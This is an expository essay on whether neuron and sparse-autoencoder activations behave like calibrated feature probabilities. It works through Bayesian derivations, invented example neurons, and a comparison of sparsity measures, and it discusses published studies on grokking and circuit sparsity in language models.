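# Measuring whether neuron activations behave like feature probabilities

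## What it means for an activation to be a feature probability

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, "neuron" usually refers to a unit of the MLP block, a feed-forward stage inside each layer. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) defines such a neuron as outputting one activation at each position of the text.

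Training sets a network's weights without anyone assigning meanings to its neurons, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what each neuron responds to. Their job would be far easier if an activation were a probability. A value of 0.9 would mean that some property of the input, say a dog in a photograph, is present with probability 0.9, and a value of 0.025 would mean that it is almost certainly absent. Researchers could choose a threshold and know its error rate. As Wilam complains, lists of neurons for a concept currently tend not to state a threshold.

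In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. Testing whether an activation behaves like a probability requires a simpler definition, because we have to count how often the feature occurs. Here, a feature is a property of the input that is either present or absent, and its base rate is the share of inputs in which it is present.

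Some neurons respond to a single feature, while others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. In the vision models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, some neurons mapped cleanly to one feature, but this seemed rare in large language models. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a pattern of activation across the whole layer. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. One of their toy models had five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were common, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model stored all five, spread out like the points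 of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present too.

Interference affects whether an activation can be read as a feature's probability. If a neuron responds equally to cats and cars, its activation might still be a good probability for "cat or car", but it will be too high as a probability for "cat" on every picture of a car.

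Researchers often deal with polysemantic neurons by training a second network on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a layer's activations using a few active units from a very large set, and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents match single features better than neurons do. We can ask whether an activation is a probability for latents as well as for neurons.

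### Barlow's certainty signal

The idea predates modern networks and comes from the study of vision. In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow published *Single Units and Sensation*, in which he proposed five "speculative dogmas" (reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). According to the fifth, a high firing rate in a high-level sensory neuron corresponds to high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature, the pattern it responds to, is present. Two of the others are that the sensory system represents a stimulus with as few active neurons as it can, and that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons. Barlow thus proposed sparse activity and graded certainty together, although neither implies the other.

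Barlow had made the claim more tentatively three years earlier, in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969). He argued that the hard part of recognising a pattern is to avoid responding to stimuli that share only some of its parts. Real responses are graded, so a purely logical detector, either on or off, could not fully account for them. He asked whether the grading might carry the degree of certainty, and worked out how an ideal cell would respond if its trigger feature were an increase in light. Its response would be −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the observed number of light quanta under the null hypothesis that the light has not increased. The response is therefore stronger when the observation would be less likely without an increase. He and W. R. Levick compared the calculated curves with recordings from two cells in a cat's retina and found a partial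 match. One main difference was that the real responses levelled off at about 100 impulses per second.

Barlow's quantity measures surprise, not the probability that the feature is present. He deliberately left prior probabilities to the rest of the brain and held that the eyes should supply only the probability of the sensory events under each hypothesis. If an observation occurs in 90% of inputs with the feature and 2.5% of inputs without it, Barlow's measure depends only on the 2.5%, so it is the same at any base rate. The probability that the feature is present given the observation, however, is 0.9 at a base rate of 20% and only about 0.27 at a base rate of 1%.

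Later writers have not always distinguished probabilities from their logarithms. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) lists Barlow's 1969 paper first among proposals in which responses are proportional to probabilities, although Barlow's curves show negative logarithms. It contrasts these proposals with many others in which responses are linear in the logarithm of a probability. Some animal evidence favours the logarithm. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes an experiment in which a monkey saw four shapes one after another and then chose a red or a green target with its eyes. Each shape carried a fixed weight of evidence, and the reward depended on the sum of the four weights. The firing rate rose linearly with that sum. This is good evidence that neurons can track certainty, but on a log-odds scale, where values can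 exceed 1 and must be converted before they can be read as probabilities.

### The sigmoid neuron as a posterior

In artificial networks the conversion has a standard form. Write *f* for "the feature is present" and *x* for the neuron's inputs. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so that a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. Bayes' rule, in logarithms of odds, reads

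$$\log\frac{P(f\mid x)}{P(\neg f\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(f)}{P(\neg f)}+\log\frac{P(x\mid f)}{P(x\mid \neg f)}$$

The left side is the posterior log odds, which take the evidence into account. The right side has the prior log odds, which the base rate determines, and the log of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is with the feature and without it.

A neuron can only add up weighted inputs, so the last term has to break into a sum with one piece per input. It does if the inputs are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the feature is present, no input gives further information about another. In *Logical Activation Functions*, Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021) present this sum as exactly what a layer of a network computes, with the bias as the prior and the weighted inputs as the evidence. They describe the evidence simply as independent, but the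 derivation requires conditional independence. For example, fur and a wet nose are both signs of a dog, so they will be correlated across a collection of photographs, but they must be independent among the photographs with dogs and also among those without.

Each piece must also be linear in its input. If the inputs are 0 or 1 this comes for free, since a straight line can pass through any two points. Let $p_i$ be the probability that input *i* is on when the feature is present, and $q_i$ the same when it is absent. Then

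$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{q_i(1-p_i)},\qquad b=\log\frac{P(f)}{P(\neg f)}+\sum_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$$

and the neuron's weighted sum $z=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$ equals the posterior log odds. The bias contains a little more than the prior, because an input that stays off is evidence too. The last step is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns log odds into a probability: $P(f\mid x)=\sigma(z)$.

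*Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018) makes the usual assumption for continuous inputs, which is that they follow one Gaussian distribution when the feature is present and another when it is absent, with different means but the same covariance. The squared terms in the two densities then cancel, leaving a linear expression. The inputs can be correlated, because the weights can account for the shared covariance. If the covariances differ, squared terms remain, and no single sigmoid neuron on those inputs computes the posterior.

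For example, suppose 20% of the photographs show a dog, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The neuron has one input, which is on in 90% of the dog photographs and 2.5% of the others, so the likelihood ratio when it is on is 36. The posterior odds are then 0.25 × 36 = 9, and the probability is 9/10, or 0.9. Equivalently, the log odds are −1.39 + 3.58 ≈ 2.20, and σ(2.20) is 0.9. When the input is off, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.975, about 0.103, so the odds are 1/39 and the probability is 0.025. A neuron with a bias of −3.66 and a weight of 5.86 produces these two probabilities.

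Suppose the neuron also has a second input that is an exact copy of the first, with the same weight, and the bias is adjusted by the same rule. When both inputs are on, the sum counts the same evidence twice, giving odds of 324 and an activation of 0.997, although the true probability is still 0.9. Training might correct this error by halving the weights, but more complex dependence between inputs may not have a linear correction. *Probability matching in perceptrons* reports that perceptrons (single-layer networks) match reward probabilities with high accuracy when the cues give independent signals, and its full title lists conditional dependence as one of the complications.

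The derivation shows only that a neuron's activation can be a feature probability. In *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, McClelland (2013) states that units with a logistic (sigmoid) function compute Bayesian posteriors when their biases and weights equal the logarithms of the right probabilities. Training sets the weights to meet an objective that usually concerns the network's final output, so nothing pushes a neuron in the middle towards those logarithms. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, even when it is the wrong probability. In the dog example, doubling the bias and the weight would raise the activation from the correct 0.9 to 0.988.

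Lowe and colleagues see some merit in the interpretation and point to earlier work that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and sentiment. Those findings show that a neuron's activation can go up and down with a feature, but they don't establish whether its values match any frequency.

### A unit that is a probability by construction, and one that is not

There is a kind of network in which the reading needs no such luck. A restricted Boltzmann machine has two layers of on-off units. The visible units *v* hold the data, for instance the pixels of a black-and-white picture, and the hidden units *h* mediate the correlations among them. Connections run only between the two layers. The machine gives every joint configuration an energy, and lower energy means higher probability:

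$$E(v,h)=-\sum_i a_i v_i-\sum_j b_j h_j-\sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij} h_j,\qquad P(v,h)\propto e^{-E(v,h)}$$

Fix the visible units and compare the case $h_j=1$ with the case $h_j=0$. Every term without $h_j$ cancels, and the difference in energy is $b_j+\sum_i v_i W_{ij}$. That difference is the log odds that the hidden unit is on, which gives the formula in *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021):

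$$P(h_j=1\mid v)=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_i v_i W_{ij}\Big)$$

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the probability that a hidden unit is on, given the visible units, does not depend on the other hidden units, because units in the same layer are not connected. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a nontrivial fact that is true only for this special class of Boltzmann machines.

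So the hidden unit's value is exactly a posterior probability, whatever the weights. It is the probability that $h_j = 1$, where $h_j$ is a variable in the machine's own model of the data, so anyone who wants to call $h_j$ "dog" still has to check it against labeled photographs. Programs that run such a machine often use this probability to draw a 0 or a 1 at random, so a recorded value may be a single draw rather than the probability itself. If the probability is 0.9, each draw is still 0 or 1, and only the average over many draws is about 0.9.

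*A Bayesian Approach to Recurrence in Neural Networks* (2019) derives the sigmoid from a different starting point. It assumes that every hidden unit is the probability that some feature exists in the observations so far, and it also assumes conditional independence. Treating hidden units as probabilities is a principle for designing networks here, and we can infer little from it about a network built and trained without it.

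Most current networks no longer use the sigmoid between layers. Its curve flattens at both ends, so the training signal passing back through it shrinks towards zero, which Lowe and colleagues give as the main reason for its decline. The popular replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, *z*), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum is unchanged. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (di Sarra and Roudi, 2026) compares several kinds of hidden unit. The mean of an on-off unit is a sigmoid of its input, so an input of 3 gives a mean of 0.95. A ReLU hidden unit can take any value from zero upwards, and its mean for the same input is just over 3, which is a magnitude and too large to be a probability.

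A ReLU neuron's activation has no upper bound, and its scale is also arbitrary. If the neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, its activations become ten times as large, but the network still computes the same function. The raw activation therefore cannot be a probability.

Reading the activation as log odds does not work either. ReLU maps every negative sum to zero, which, as Lowe and colleagues observe, discards all the evidence that the feature is absent. Sums of −0.1 and −5 correspond to probabilities of 0.48 and 0.007, yet both give an activation of 0. Applying a sigmoid to the ReLU output never gives a value below 0.5, so the result cannot represent even the base rate of a feature that is present 20% of the time. Smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU cut off negative values in much the same way.

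Rescaling a neuron's activations to between 0 and 1 doesn't make them probabilities. If the recorded activations range from 0 to 12, dividing by 12 turns an activation of 6 into 0.5, but the feature need not be present in half of the inputs that score 0.5. Converting activations into probabilities requires inputs labeled for whether the feature is present. The same is true of sparse autoencoder latents, which in common designs take nonnegative values with no upper limit.

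### Sparse, vertex-aligned, calibrated

If a neuron's activation were an excellent estimate of the probability that a rare feature is present, it would be close to 0 on most inputs and close to 1 on a few, and its values would match the frequency of the feature. Finding one of these three properties does not establish the others.

Sparsity describes how activity is distributed, without reference to any feature. Lifetime sparsity is how rarely or unevenly one neuron is active across many inputs, and population sparsity is how few neurons are active, or how unevenly activity is spread across them, on a single input. A neuron that switched on at random for one input in fifty would be very sparse, even though its activation would carry no information about the input.

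Vertex alignment is how close a layer's activations, scaled to the range 0 to 1, are to the extreme values 0 and 1. The scaled activations are the coordinates of a point in a cube with one dimension per neuron, and the cube's vertices are the points where every value is 0 or 1. (For values that sum to 1, the vertices are those of a simplex, where one value is 1 and the others are 0.) Measuring vertex alignment also requires no labels. It is easy to confuse with axis alignment, the degree to which the structure in a layer's activations lies along single neurons rather than mixtures of them. Superposition concerns axis alignment.

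Calibration means that stated values match observed frequencies, so 90% of the inputs that receive 0.9 contain the feature. It is defined only for a particular feature and a particular population of inputs, and a neuron that is perfectly calibrated on photographs from a dog show may not be on photographs of city streets. Wilam uses "calibrated" differently, to describe a profile that gives a neuron's response in units of that neuron's own ordinary spread, so a value of 2 means two such spreads. Such values can be repeatable and comparable between neurons without being probabilities.

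These properties are related, which helps to explain the confusion. If a neuron is calibrated, its average activation equals the feature's base rate, so a calibrated neuron for a rare feature must have a low average. A neuron that outputs only 0 and 1 is calibrated only if it never makes a mistake. On ambiguous inputs, calibration requires intermediate values. If half of all photographs with a certain kind of blur show a dog, the right value for them is 0.5, and a value closer to 0 or 1 would be less accurate as a probability. Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well the activation separates inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not, whatever scale the activation uses.

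Four invented neurons show how much these things can differ. All four receive the same 100 inputs, 20 of which contain the feature.

| Neuron | Activation | Inputs with this activation | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| A | 0.025 | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| C | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| D | 0.6 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
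| D | 0.4 | 80 | 2 | 78 |

Neuron A, the dog detector from the worked case, is informative but fallible, and its values match how often the feature is present. The feature appears in 18 of the 20 inputs where A is 0.9 and in 2 of the 80 where A is 0.025. These values are close to 1 and 0 but don't reach them. Whether A counts as sparse depends on whether 0.025 is treated as inactive.

Neuron B's activation is unrelated to the feature, although it looks the tidiest of the neurons, silent on 80 inputs and fully on for the other 20. The feature is present in 4 of the 20 inputs where B is on and in 16 of the 80 where it is off, which is 20% in both cases. B may detect something else, but its activations are confident, inaccurate estimates of this feature's probability.

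Neuron C always outputs the base rate, like a forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains one day in five. Its output is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one input from another.

Neuron D splits the inputs exactly as A does, so it separates those with the feature from those without it equally well, but its values are wrong. Its 0.6 is too low for inputs that have the feature 90% of the time, and its 0.4 is far too high for inputs that have it 2.5% of the time. Anyone with labels for these inputs could turn D into A by replacing 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.4 with 0.025. Replacing each of B's values with the feature's frequency among the inputs that receive that value gives 0.2 on every input, which turns B into neuron C.

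## Recording activations and measuring how sparse they are

To produce a table like the one for neurons A to D from a real network, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and records each unit's output in a grid with one row per input and one column per unit. Lifetime sparsity is calculated from a single column of this grid, and population sparsity from a single row. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses the same formula for both.

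The two results can differ a lot. Suppose five neurons each fire on a fifth of the inputs. If exactly one is active on each input, the activity is sparse by both measures. If all five fire together, each column is as sparse as before, but every row is either silent or fully active. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that population sparseness is surprisingly poorly correlated with lifetime sparseness for some coding schemes. The scores below measure lifetime sparsity, because whether one neuron's activation is a probability is a question about its column. Work on sparse autoencoders more often reports a row measure, the average number of latents active on an input.

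### Four measures and four neurons

Write $a_i$ for a neuron's activation on input *i*, and *N* for the number of inputs. The simplest measure, L0, is the number of inputs on which the activation isn't zero. Since many units output tiny values where one would like to see zero, researchers often count only the activations above some threshold ε:

$$L_0=\#\{i:\ |a_i|>\varepsilon\}$$

The Treves-Rolls ratio, named after two neuroscientists, is the squared mean divided by the mean square:

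$$T=\frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i^2}$$

For a neuron that outputs only 0 and 1, *T* is the share of inputs on which it is on. For other neurons, *T* also depends on how strongly they respond. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* applies *T* to the hidden units of artificial networks, and lists among its advantages that it works for both on-off and graded responses and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. *T* is 1 when all activations are equal, and *Creative destruction* gives its minimum as 1/*N*, reached when a single unit (here, a single input) accounts for all the activity.

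A low *T* therefore means high sparsity. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* reports 1 − *T* instead, and the formula in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning* also divides that by 1 − 1/*N*, so that the sparsest possible neuron scores exactly 1. But in *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, a "lifetime sparseness" close to 1 means that a cell responds about equally to every odour. A published sparseness of 0.9 can mean either very sparse or hardly sparse at all, so the formula is worth checking.

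The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the activations with the square root of their summed squares, and runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (a single non-zero value):

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{N}-\sum_i |a_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

For activations that are never negative, the fraction in the numerator of the Hoyer formula equals $\sqrt{NT}$. Hoyer and Treves-Rolls therefore always rank neurons by sparsity in the same order when the number of inputs is fixed, so their agreement adds no evidence.

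The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the activations from smallest to largest, so that $a_{(1)}$ is the smallest:

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_i a_i}\cdot\frac{N-k+\frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

When a neuron has only two activation levels, its Gini index is the share of total activation that comes from inputs at the higher level, minus the share of inputs at that level. Neuron A's activations add up to 20, of which 18 come from the 20 inputs at 0.9, so its Gini index is 18/20 − 0.2 = 0.7.

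| Measure | Sparser when | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, all non-zero activations | lower | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| L0, activations above 0.5 | lower | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Treves-Rolls ratio | lower | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hoyer | higher | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gini | higher | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.07 |

Neuron B, whose activation is unrelated to the feature, is the sparsest on every row except the second. Refining the formulas would not change this, because all four measures ignore the order of the inputs. A perfect detector would output 1 on the 20 inputs with the feature and 0 on the other 80. B outputs the same numbers on the wrong inputs, so it must get the same scores.

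The second row shows how the choice of threshold affects measured sparsity. With a cutoff of 0.5, A and D each have 20 active inputs and look equally sparse, although their Treves-Rolls ratios are 0.25 and 0.97. Neuron C never reaches 0.5, so it counts as silent on all 100 inputs and ranks as the sparsest of the four. At a cutoff of 0.1, C and D are active on all 100 inputs, while A still has 20 active inputs. At 0.01, A is active on all 100 too. Neuroscientists also have to choose a threshold. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* uses four spikes for its multi-unit data.

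Negative activations can make the Treves-Rolls ratio misleading. A neuron that outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean of zero, so its ratio is 0, the sparsest value, even though its activation is never zero. Taking absolute values first gives 1, the least sparse value. Another option is to split the neuron into a positive part and a negative part and score each as a separate unit, which makes more sense if different things cause the positive and negative activations.

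### Hurley and Rickard's criteria

The choice between formulas can be based on how each one reacts when the data change. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008 preprint, published in 2009) sets out six ways a good measure should react and checks fifteen measures against them. Four of these criteria come from work on inequality, which explains their names. The table restates all six for one neuron's activations. The columns for L0, Hoyer and Gini use the paper's results. The column for the Treves-Rolls ratio, which the paper did not test, follows from the argument below.

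| Criterion | Change to the activations | Sparsity should | L0 | L0 with threshold | Hoyer | Gini | Treves-Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some activation from a stronger input to a weaker one, keeping their order | fall | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiply all of them by the same positive number | stay the same | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive number to all of them | fall | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
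| Cloning | Include every input twice | stay the same | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bill Gates | Keep raising one activation | rise | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | Add inputs with zero activation | rise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

L0 does badly because it ignores the size of the values. In Hurley and Rickard's example, a Robin Hood step turns the list 0, 1, 3, 5 into 0, 2, 3, 4, which makes the activity more even but leaves the number of zeros the same. They call plain L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data, where hardly anything is exactly zero, and they also consider the dependence on a threshold undesirable. Plain L0 fails Cloning as well, but it passes if the count is divided by the number of inputs.

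For the Treves-Rolls ratio, write μ for the mean activation and σ² for the variance. The mean square is μ² + σ², so

$$T=\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

A Robin Hood step reduces the variance without changing the mean, so *T* rises and sparsity falls, as it should. Scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so *T* stays the same. Adding a constant raises the mean but not the variance, and cloning changes neither. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure that meets Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also meets Bill Gates and Babies, so the ratio meets all six criteria.

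The preprint's table appears to contradict this because of what looks like a slip in the algebra. It marks the measure closest to *T*, the ratio of the square root of the summed squares to the sum, as failing Rising Tide. But for a fixed number of inputs, the Hoyer measure is an increasing function of that ratio, and Hoyer passes. The preprint also names Gini as the only measure to satisfy every criterion, whereas *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that the 2009 article found two, Gini and the pq-mean. The pq-mean is a ratio of two kinds of average. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, it is minus the square root of *T*, which fits the argument above.

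Hoyer fails only the Cloning criterion, but this matters in practice because its scores change with the number of inputs, and researchers rarely record the same number. On 100 inputs, neuron A scores 0.56 and neuron B scores 0.61. On 10,000 inputs in the same proportions, A falls to 0.51 and B to 0.56, so B on the larger set scores the same as A on the smaller one. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is an arguable criterion for some applications, and that Hoyer satisfies all the other criteria when the number of values is fixed. Hoyer scores are therefore safe to compare within one dataset.

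The criteria describe sparsity well, but some conflict with the requirements for a probability. Dividing all of neuron A's activations by ten would give 0.09 and 0.0025, which are far too low as probabilities, yet the Scaling criterion requires the sparsity score to stay the same.

### Which inputs, and how to count them

A neuron's measured sparsity depends on how often the feature occurs in the dataset. Neuron A outputs 0.9 on 90% of the inputs with the feature and on 2.5% of those without it. Its Treves-Rolls ratio rises from 0.25 on the original dataset to 0.49 on a balanced test set, with the feature in half the inputs, and drops to 0.11 if the feature occurs in only 2% of inputs. Neuron B fires on a fifth of the inputs with or without the feature, so its ratio is 0.20 on all three sets. B is therefore sparser than A on the original and balanced sets, but A is sparser once the feature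 is rare enough.

Selecting inputs by activation distorts the sparsity score more, and researchers often begin with the inputs that activate a neuron most. On its 20 strongest inputs, neuron A outputs 0.9 every time, so its Treves-Rolls ratio is 1.00, the same as for the constant neuron C. Any sparsity score needs to be computed on a sample drawn without regard to the neuron's activations.

A single extreme input can also change *T* a lot. If a neuron outputs 1 on 99 inputs and 30 on the last, *T* is 0.17, sparser than B, because squaring gives the largest value so much weight. Without that input, *T* is 1.00. The Gini index with all 100 inputs is 0.22, which is much closer to how most people would describe a neuron that is active on every input. For units with occasional huge activations, Gini is the better choice, or at least a useful second measure.

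For text, the measured sparsity also depends on whether activations are counted per token or per text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has one activation per token. Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of tokens, scattered at random, and each text is 100 tokens long. If a text counts as active when any of its tokens is, the neuron is active in 87% of texts. A neuron that is active on every token of French texts, and nowhere else, could also be active on 2% of tokens, but it would be active in only 2% of equally long texts. Averaging activations over the tokens of a text, instead of taking the maximum, dilutes a brief strong response. The unit should match the feature, because being a comma is a property of a token and being written in French is usually a property of the whole text.

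### Rescaling to the range 0 to 1

The researcher has to choose a mapping for ReLU neurons and most latents, and this choice can change the scores more than any property of the neuron does. The table gives the Treves-Rolls ratio of the four neurons after applying several common mappings.

| Rescaling | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Divide by the maximum | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
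| Subtract the minimum, then divide by the range | 0.20 | 0.20 | undefined | 0.20 |
| Replace each value by its rank | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Fit a sigmoid to labels for the feature | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the maximum is the mildest option, since it leaves the Treves-Rolls, Hoyer and Gini measures unchanged. It does change threshold counts. Neuron D's values of 0.6 and 0.4 become 1 and 0.67, so with a cutoff of 0.5 its number of active inputs rises from 20 to 100. The maximum is also sensitive to outliers. If a neuron's activations normally range from 0 to 12 and one unusual input produces 60, the normal peak of 12 becomes 0.2.

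Subtracting the minimum doesn't change a ReLU neuron that is sometimes at zero. For D, it removes the constant 0.4 that made the neuron look dense, and D becomes as sparse as B. Under the Rising Tide criterion, adding a constant to every activation lowers sparsity, so subtracting one raises it. The subtraction may be appropriate if the next layer's bias could produce the same effect as the constant, but the resulting sparsity is due as much to the subtraction as to the neuron.

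Dividing by the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, and setting anything larger to 1, handles the odd input of 60. But it fails for a ReLU neuron that fires on fewer than 1% of inputs, because its 99th percentile is zero. The percentile must then be calculated from the non-zero activations only. Replacing every value by its rank removes the information that a sparsity score needs. Ranks without ties are evenly spaced, so on a large sample every neuron without ties has a Treves-Rolls ratio of 0.75. In the table, A, B and D have many ties, and they all get 0.86.

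Passing activations through a sigmoid keeps them between 0 and 1, but the result depends on the sigmoid's midpoint and slope. The standard sigmoid turns B's 0 and 1 into 0.5 and 0.73, which raises its ratio from 0.20 to 0.97. If labels for the feature are available, a principled choice is the midpoint and slope that best predict whether the feature is present. Like the earlier replacement of values with frequencies, this turns D into A and B into C, which removes all of B's apparent sparsity. However, the result then describes the neuron together with one feature rather than the neuron alone.

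### Units that never fire

A unit that outputs zero on every input has no Treves-Rolls ratio, Hoyer score or Gini index, because each formula divides zero by zero. Researchers can leave such units out or assign them a score. Assigning a score has a large effect in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, August 2026), which applies several sparsity measures to small networks.

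Leon studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and some combination of seven mechanisms borrowed from biology, with 20 training runs per combination. In one task, sparse parity, each input is a list of 40 values of +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first three. In the other, noisy XOR, the network sorts points from four clusters into two classes, each made up of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. Leon measured lifetime sparsity as the share of inputs on which a neuron is inactive, averaged over neurons. The cutoff for activity was 0.0001 for parity and 0.0000001 for XOR. He also calculated the Hoyer measure along both rows and columns, and the share of dead neurons, which have practically no activity on any input.

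In the combination that solved parity fastest, lifetime sparsity was 0.863, but 83.3% of the neurons were dead, and each dead neuron counts as 1 in the average. The remaining neurons were therefore inactive on only about 18% of inputs on average. One of the XOR combinations had a similar lifetime sparsity, 0.883, but it had no dead neurons, and its average neuron was active on about 12% of inputs.

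The same problem affects Leon's comparison of good and bad parity networks. The column-wise Hoyer score averaged about 0.857 in the fifteen best combinations and 0.498 in the fifteen worst, but about 71.3% of neurons in the best group were dead, compared with almost none in the worst. A dead neuron must count as 1 here too, since the fastest combination's score of 0.855 would otherwise be impossible. Without the dead neurons, the best group's average is about 0.50, so its living neurons were no more selective on this measure than those in the networks that learned slowly.

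Part of the sparsity also came from the target set for homeostasis, which Leon found the most consistently helpful of the seven mechanisms. Homeostasis raises a neuron's firing threshold when the neuron is active on more than 12% of inputs and lowers it when the neuron is active on fewer, which pushes its lifetime sparsity toward 0.88. The fastest parity networks came close to this value on average, although most of their neurons had a sparsity of 1 and the rest averaged about 0.18.

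Leon's networks still learned much sooner with all the mechanisms on. They reached perfect accuracy on new parity examples at epoch 18, compared with epoch 137 with all of them off (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Leon reads the dead neurons as a sign that the network had compressed its computation. There is good evidence for this, since with the fastest combination of mechanisms, about seven neurons were enough to reproduce all the full network's decisions on the training set. But a network that needs few neurons doesn't necessarily have neurons that rarely fire. For lifetime sparsity, it is safest to report the share of dead neurons separately and average over the others.

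### Where in the layer to record

In the strongest recent claim about neurons in language models, "sparse" also means that a task needs few units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, concluded that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured the latents, partly because of where researchers had recorded the neurons.

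There are two obvious places to record activations in an MLP block. The first is just after the nonlinear function, where there is one number for each neuron. The second is the block's output, which is computed by multiplying these numbers by another matrix, the down projection. The block adds this output to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer contributes. Earlier work on circuits often used the output as the neuron baseline, but each number in it mixes all the neurons in the block, so it is not a neuron's activation in the sense used here.

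A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to perform some task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, using an existing test of subject-verb agreement. The model sees the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has" as the next word. They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. In each pair, one sentence had a singular subject and the other had a plural subject.

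The procedure first gives each unit an attribution score, an estimate of how much the unit's change between the two sentences affects the model's preference between the two verbs. It keeps the *k* units with the highest scores and sets every other unit to its average activation. If *m* is the strength of the preference for the right verb, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

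where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job. A second score, completeness, is the same fraction with only the circuit's units at their averages, and it should be 0. The smaller the *k* that achieves both, the sparser the basis. The same neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position.

With the usual attribution method, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which calculates attribution scores after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that holds for the sentence in question. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with SAE latents closed. So in the same network, the apparent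 sparsity of neurons depended on both the recording site and the ranking method.

In tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, circuits were again about 100 times smaller on the 2B model and substantially smaller on the 9B model, with neurons close to the latents. The claim of parity with SAEs is well supported for this task, but the evidence comes from short template sentences about a single point of grammar, and the latents came from particular sets of publicly available autoencoders. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

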